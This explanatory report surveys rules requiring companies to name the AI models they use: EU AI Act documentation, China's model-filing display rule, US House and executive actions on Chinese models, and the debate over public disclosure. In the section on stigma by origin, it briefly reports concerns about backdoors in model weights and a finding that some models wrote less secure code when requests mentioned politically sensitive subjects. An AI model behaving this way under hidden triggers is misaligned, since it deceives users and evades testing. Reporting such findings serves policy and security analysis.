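Laws on software inventories cover AI models only incidentally. Some newer rules deal with AI directly and require a company to name its model. In the European Union, the company usually has to tell a regulator or another company, while in China it has to show the name in the app itself. The United States has no general rule of this kind, but it has banned one Chinese developer's products from civilian agencies, and some politicians want companies to reveal whether they use Chinese models.

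### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats the developer of a general-purpose model separately from the company that sells a finished AI system. A general-purpose model can perform many different tasks and fit into many products. Large language models normally qualify, but a camera's person detector doesn't.

#### What developers must tell the companies that build on their models

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that plan to build the models into their own systems. The documentation must include the model's intended tasks, release date, architecture, number of weights and licence, and information about its training data. The act doesn't require developers to include a hash or identify a parent model.

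A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 fills most of these gaps. Its documentation form has fields for the model's name and public versions, for evidence of authenticity such as a hash, and for any earlier general-purpose model that the developer modified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the code, but Meta refused.

Developers must also publish a summary of their training data. In the European Commission's template for the summary, they declare the model's versioned name and the models it derives from, so anyone can look these up. But the summary doesn't list the products that use the model, so the camera's owner would have to know the model's name first.

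The camera brand might get none of the private documentation. Developers don't have to provide it if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, architecture and instructions for use, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the act calls a systemic risk. This exemption makes sense for the contractor, which can read the public model page, but it doesn't help the brand if the contractor won't say which model it used. Some open-weight models don't qualify, because the Commission doesn't accept licences that require large users to negotiate separate terms, as Kimi K3's does.

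Fine-tuning creates another gap. Under Commission guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the developer of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the open-weight model took 9,000 units of computing to train, the contractor would have a developer's duties only if it used more than 3,000 units to modify it. If it used 90, it would have no duty as a developer to tell the camera brand which model it started from. Cursor's training of Composer 2 would be far above the limit, based on the share of computing that Cursor reported.

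#### The file and the public database

The act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. These include AI for sorting job applications or assessing credit, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

The seller of a high-risk system must keep a technical file for ten years and show it to authorities on request. The file has to describe any pre-trained systems from other companies and how the seller used or modified them. If a recruitment company fine-tuned an open-weight model to rank applicants, an authority should be able to learn that from the file. But the act doesn't specify how precisely the seller must identify the model, so one seller might give a version and a hash while another writes only "a commercially available language model".

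The company must also have a written agreement with the suppliers of its AI components, covering the information and technical access it needs to comply. The agreement would give it a better basis for asking about lineage than the camera brand has, since a camera that only detects people is probably not high-risk.

Sellers of systems for the listed uses must register them in an EU database, most of which will be public. Each entry lists the seller, the system's trade name, its purpose, a short description of its inputs and logic, and the countries where it is on sale. The database has no field for the underlying model. If two recruitment tools used the same faulty model, their entries would appear unrelated, and an investigator would have to request both technical files to find the connection. AI in medical devices and other regulated products doesn't need an entry in this database.

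#### What a buyer or user sees

A business that buys a high-risk system gets instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy and known limitations. The instructions must identify the seller but don't have to name the model.

Companies have to tell ordinary users less. Since August 2026, a company has had to design any AI system that talks to people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The camera's app could comply with the message "You are talking to an AI assistant". This message doesn't identify the language model, so it would stay correct if the contractor replaced the model.

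### China's rule for apps

In China, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must file it with the authorities. This requirement covers most chatbots. In April 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, told apps already online to display the name and filing number of the model they use, either in a prominent place or on the product's details page.

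A filing number combines a place, a name and a date, as in Beijing-YunQue-20230821, which belongs to a ByteDance language model. The regulator publishes the numbers, so users can check that the model in an app's notice has been filed. An app that only calls someone else's filed model goes through a simpler registration with a local office. By the end of 2024, the regulator had recorded 302 filed services. Local offices registered 105 apps that year.

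If the camera brand sold its product in China, the owner would learn more about the language model under this rule than under the EU's rules. The owner could see the model's name without knowing anything about the contractor. The person detector would still have no label, because it doesn't generate anything. The rule also doesn't cover companies that use a model only internally.

The filing number doesn't identify particular weights, since it contains no version or hash. A developer could improve the model many times while apps kept showing the same number. The number therefore works like an alias, and a user couldn't tell from it whether last month's safety test was run on the current version.

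Evidence of compliance is indirect. In the first phase of a 2025 campaign against misuse of AI, the regulator acted against more than 3,500 AI products, some for skipping filing or registration and others for different violations. This shows that the regulator enforces its AI rules, but not how many apps display the right model's name. A researcher could check a sample of several hundred apps for a notice with a valid number, but would need server records, or at least behavioural tests, to find out whether the named model generates the answers.

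### The House investigation in the United States

Two committees of the US House of Representatives have tried to find out which American companies use Chinese models. They began by sending letters to Airbnb and Anysphere on 29 April 2026, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). The letter to Anysphere was about Composer 2. Airbnb received one because it had publicly said that it relied on Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, which it called "fast and cheap".

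In early July Andy Fang, a co-founder of the food delivery company DoorDash, wrote on social media that DoorDash had added Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 to its internal code review system, and that this worked better than using only American models. At the end of the month the committees' chairmen wrote to DoorDash too. They asked it to list by 14 August every Chinese model it used and all the safety tests it had run on them, and to send the responsible staff to a briefing by 21 August, according to 凤凰网's *给特朗普送外卖的公司用中国AI，美议员忍不了* (2026).

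All three companies' use of Chinese models was already public when the letters arrived. Airbnb and DoorDash had talked about theirs, and an outside developer had exposed Cursor's. A company that used the same models and kept quiet would have been much less likely to get a letter.

#### Why the use is hard to track

The committees published their report on 20 November. Its first finding is that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but that "much of that use is hard to track", as the House Homeland Security Committee put it. One reason is that a company can download the weights without a commercial relationship with the developer. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the report, neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one, so a search of their accounts for payments to Alibaba or Moonshot would have found nothing.

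The available totals don't identify users either. The committees' report says Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads on the leading site for open models, but a single download can end up in many products or none. The Jerusalem Post's *Top House Republicans urge Trump to back cheaper US AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, says that the three most-used models in October on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese. OpenRouter can count only the text that passes through its own service, so a count like this could miss Airbnb's customised Qwen models, which run through American hosting companies.

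#### What Airbnb and DoorDash disclosed

Airbnb uses Qwen in a customer service assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day. A second, fine-tuned model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Two days before the report came out, Airbnb told Reuters that its AI activity "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models" and that it used only a limited number of Chinese ones. Both accounts could be accurate, since a few models can do a lot of work and still make up a small share of a large company's AI use. A disclosure rule would have to specify whether companies should report the number of models, the amount of work they do, or their share of the company's AI use.

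DoorDash's engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. The company counted 25 model families that it had authorised and put to "non-trivial" use, which it defined as at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs, so all 25 might have cost as little as $125,000. DoorDash said replacing a Chinese model built into a larger system could take up to six months, but it could move most other uses almost immediately.

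A cost threshold keeps brief experiments off the list, but it would work badly for devices. Once the camera's person detector is in the firmware, it runs on the owner's electricity, so the brand could sell a million cameras without spending $5,000 to run the model.

The committees got most of their evidence about these companies from the companies themselves, in documents, written answers and briefings. DoorDash's figure of 25 is therefore a supplier's declaration, though it was made to Congress, which is riskier to mislead than a customer reading a website. The part of the report that Bot Mutiny reviewed doesn't accuse any of the three companies of breaking the law.

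#### A provenance standard and an AIBOM

Smalley reported that the chairmen made 12 recommendations, including a standard for model provenance and an AI bill of materials. They also want to keep Chinese models out of federal systems and contract work, with a narrow waiver process, and out of high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. Agencies couldn't enforce either restriction without a way to establish a model's origin.

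A standard would have to define what counts as a Chinese model. An unmodified Qwen model is clearly Chinese, even on an American server. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B is harder to classify, because DeepSeek made it by training a model from the American company Meta on answers from DeepSeek's own model. Most of its architecture and original training are American, but a Chinese company did the last round of training. If an American firm then fine-tuned it again, people could reasonably disagree about which country to list. A standard could avoid this dispute by requiring disclosure of the model's whole lineage and letting each buyer decide which earlier models matter.

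The AIBOM would carry this information from one company to the next. It would make honest suppliers' answers easier to search, but it wouldn't by itself expose a contractor that omitted the Chinese parent.

The chairmen accept that companies choose these models for their price, performance and flexibility. Their statement about the DoorDash letter, the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026), also calls for "appropriately tailored safeguards in sensitive and high-risk applications". On that view, a model's origin matters more if it helps to run a power grid than if it reviews a delivery company's code.

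### A plan to make companies post their use of Chinese models

The Trump administration has considered a simpler rule. On 18 November 2026 Reuters reported that the Treasury Department and the White House science office had discussed making companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI models. Officials hoped to discourage use of the models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing, according to the story, which The Jerusalem Post carried as *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. It wasn't clear whether the idea was gaining support or would become a formal rule.

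Airbnb's customers would learn from a notice of this kind that some of the company's software uses Qwen, but not whether Qwen had written a particular reply. The camera brand's website might have no notice, because the brand doesn't know which model its contractor fine-tuned. To cover such cases, the rule would have to make companies ask their suppliers and report when a supplier refuses to answer.

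Congress has also considered legislation to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Such warnings are more useful to a company choosing a model than to someone who has already bought a product and doesn't know which model it contains.

### What government contractors must find out

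Government buyers have more power than consumers, because they can refuse to pay. The Department of Homeland Security has ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and remove those they already have. The order is dated 24 July 2026, but the government did not publish it until 20 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). It exempts national security systems, and agencies can request exceptions. Private companies and individuals may keep using DeepSeek's models for their own purposes, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

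The order also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". That phrase clearly seems to include a chatbot that runs on DeepSeek's weights. It is less clear whether the phrase includes the Meta model that DeepSeek retrained, or an accounting program whose developers used DeepSeek to help write the code. The accounting program would contain no model, so neither an AIBOM nor a search of its files would show that DeepSeek was used.

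#### A reasonable inquiry

The government issued the order under a 2018 law on supply chain security. The standard contract clause for such orders requires a bidder to state that it has made a "reasonable inquiry" and to disclose any banned products it would supply or use. For a reasonable inquiry, the company only has to look for information it already has, and it doesn't have to conduct an audit. A contractor that later discovers a banned product must report it within three business days.

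Suppose an agency buys the home security camera, and the contractor that supplied its language model has secretly fine-tuned a DeepSeek model. The brand's files name only the contractor, so the brand could search them, find no mention of DeepSeek and truthfully say that it had made a reasonable inquiry. If it had asked the contractor and got an honest answer, it would have had to disclose the model. The clause is fair to companies that couldn't have known, but it gives companies little reason to ask their suppliers.

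Some politicians want a broader ban. Senator Tom Cotton has urged the Commerce Department to bar agencies and contractors from using any Chinese model, according to Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors*. Contractors would then have to check for models from dozens of developers instead of one. An earlier proposal, described in SecurityWeek's *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Block Chinese AI From Federal Agencies*, covered agencies' own use and made exceptions for research and counterterrorism.

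Other purchasing rules call for suppliers to identify models even when no model is banned. Under White House guidance from December 2025, agencies that buy large language models should request a model card or similar documentation. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which arranges contracts for many other agencies, proposed a clause that would make suppliers disclose the AI systems they use to carry out a contract and use only American ones. Because the clause would cover more than the product, the camera brand might also have to disclose an AI assistant that its staff used to answer an agency's emails.

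#### Claude as a supply-chain risk

Contractors may also have to look for an American model. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded in March by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced that military contractors could do no business with the company. Anthropic argued that the law covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. A Pentagon memo reportedly gave contractors 180 days to certify that they had complied.

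Under Hegseth's interpretation, a manufacturer would have to check whether its marketing department used Claude, while under Anthropic's it could limit the search to military work. Even the narrower search is difficult, because customers can reach Claude through the large cloud companies and through coding tools that offer several models. A contractor's invoice might show only the cloud company or the tool.

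Contractors also can't search their own systems for Claude's weights, because Anthropic doesn't publish them. They would have to search network logs and cloud accounts for calls to the model and ask each software supplier which models it uses. Code that Claude wrote before the designation contains no copy of Claude, and a certificate would need to specify whether such code counts.

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts. On 26 March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked both the Pentagon's designation under one law and a presidential order against using Anthropic's products. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, under a different law, while it considered the case, so Pentagon contractors still had a reason to check for Claude. Technical tests of Claude could not have warned contractors about the designation, because it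 was unrelated to any hidden flaw in the model's weights.

### How a false answer would come to light

A company that names the wrong model may be lying, or may be repeating a supplier's mistake. The rules differ in who could notice.

| Rule | Who gets the answer | How a false answer could come to light |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties for model developers | Companies that build on the model, and regulators on request | The Commission can demand access to the model and evaluate it |
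| EU file for high-risk systems | National authorities | They can test the system and, as a last resort, demand its source code |
| China's display rule | Anyone who opens the app | Users can spot a number that isn't on the public list, but a false claim to use a filed model needs deeper checks |
| US ban on DeepSeek in civilian agencies | The agency that buys the product | A supplier reports it later, an employee reveals it, or the agency investigates |
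| House investigation | The two committees | The committees can compare a company's answers with its documents and with other evidence |
| Proposed US website notice | The public | Employees, competitors, researchers or the model's developer can contradict it |

Access to source code may not be enough to identify the model. The contractor's server code might load a file called "model-current", and an authority would then also need the file or its hash, and records of when the server used it. The EU's authorities can demand the documentation and data behind a high-risk system, but they will have trouble checking last month's model if nobody kept a copy.

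Under the AI Act, a company that gives misleading information to national authorities can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower limit for small companies. The chance of detection matters as much for deterrence as the size of the fine. If a company thinks it has a 2% chance of being caught and fined €7.5 million, the expected fine is €150,000, which is less than many contracts are worth.

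A denial is harder to check than a name. If the contractor claims to use Qwen, a tester can compare its answers with one known model. If the contractor claims to use no Chinese model, the tester has to rule out every Chinese model on a long list. Suppose there are 100 candidates and each comparison has a 1% chance of a false match. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is

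1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more real matches. The contractor might also have fine-tuned a Chinese model until its answers no longer resembled the original's. It is therefore better to ask "Which model do you use?" than "Do you use a Chinese model?", because the answer commits the company to a claim that others can test.

### Should companies have to name their models in public?

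One argument for naming models publicly is that it helps buyers choose. Parents can't use a safety test of a particular model if they don't know which toys contain it. Small buyers lack the leverage to demand an AIBOM, so they depend on what the brand must disclose publicly.

Public statements also get more scrutiny than private ones. The conflict between Alilo's and OpenAI's statements, for example, came to light because Alilo had named its model on the toy's box. A regulator might never have noticed the conflict if the name had been in a confidential file. A model's developer often knows something about who its customers are, as do former employees and competing suppliers, but they can't correct a statement they never see.

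#### Trade secrets

A company may have spent months finding out which open-weight model works best for its product. If it has to publish the model's name, a competitor can skip that work. A supplier might also lose bargaining power. A customer who learns that an expensive service runs on a free model may ask for a discount, or download the model and do without the supplier.

The first of these costs is a real loss of competitive advantage, although the name alone doesn't reveal the company's training data, instructions or fine-tuned weights. The second is partly a benefit to the customer, who can judge what the supplier has added. Secrecy deserves more protection when a company trained a model itself and disclosing the lineage would expose an unusual method than when a supplier has done little more than rename a public model.

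#### Help for attackers

An attacker who knows that a camera uses a public detector can download the same detector and test attacks on it. For example, the attacker could search for a clothing pattern that makes the detector miss a person, then use that pattern against every camera with the same model. A public list of products by model would show attackers which products to target.

Secrecy gives limited protection, because a determined attacker can buy a camera and extract the detector, or test a remote model's answers. But a list would save attackers from doing this work for hundreds of products, so the objection has some force. A company could reduce the danger by publicly naming only the developer and model family, and giving the exact version and hash only to regulators and business customers. The public notice would then be less useful, because an owner who read about a flaw in one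 version would have to ask the brand, or check a recall notice, to learn whether the camera was affected.

#### Stigma by country of origin

The disclosure plan that Reuters reported would discourage companies from using Chinese models by embarrassing those that do, an approach Reuters calls "name and shame". In Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), Chinese experts said that the House inquiry was politically driven and would raise costs for American companies and consumers. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in the dispute, but the cost argument is plausible because price is one of the main reasons companies choose these models.

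People who want labels to state a model's origin reply that tests can't rule out every danger. Cotton's letter warns of backdoors in Chinese weights and says that "auditing produces limited assurances". The House report cites researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive subjects, which an ordinary coding test would miss. 凤凰网, a Chinese outlet, said there was no evidence that backdoors were common in Chinese models.

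Airbnb responds to such fears by saying it runs the models only through approved American providers and keeps the data separate. This is a good answer to the worry that a Chinese company could read customers' messages, but it doesn't address how the weights behave, because a backdoor would work the same way on an American server.

A model's country of origin should count for more if it predicts hidden flaws that tests miss, but there is little direct evidence on whether it does. If companies had to name every model, buyers could decide for themselves how much origin matters. A federal contractor could avoid Chinese models, a European hospital could avoid American ones, and a parent could ignore origin and look for the latest safety test. The administration's plan would require notice only for Chinese models, so a toy with a badly tested American model would need none.

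#### Labels that go out of date

A model name printed on a box can become wrong before the shop sells the toy. A web page is easier to correct, but somebody still has to update it. If a company changes its model every 30 days on average and updates the page 10 days after each change, the page is wrong a third of the time. The error may be harmless if the new model is a minor revision, or serious if it is a different model without the old one's safeguards.

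Companies can fix most of this by publishing dates as well as names. A company might state on a web page that its camera's assistant used version 2.3 from 4 May to 18 June and version 2.4 after that. Software could update the page whenever the company switched models, and an owner with a complaint about an answer from 10 June could look up the right version. The contractor would have to tell the brand about changes, which the brand can require by contract.

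#### Telling only the regulator

Confidential disclosure avoids much of the damage to trade secrets and gives attackers no public list. It also lets a regulator find every product that uses a dangerous model, which an individual owner can't do. If every toymaker registered its models, for example, the regulator could order a recall of all the affected toys without publishing the rest of the records. The register would attract thieves, so the regulator would have to protect it well.

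The public could no longer contradict false entries, so the regulator would have to check them itself. It could buy a random sample of products each year, extract the embedded models and demand server records for the remote ones. If 5% of 1,000 products had false entries and the inspectors could recognise every one, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. The sample would miss most of the false entries, but companies couldn't know in advance which products the inspectors would choose.

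Owners would also depend on the regulator to act. A parent who wanted to avoid a particular model could not do so until the regulator issued a warning. A reasonable compromise is to publish the developer, the model family and the dates of use, and to give regulators the lineage, exact version and hashes. Companies with a strong case for secrecy could ask to keep a name confidential, and it would then be marked "withheld" in the public notice instead of being left blank.
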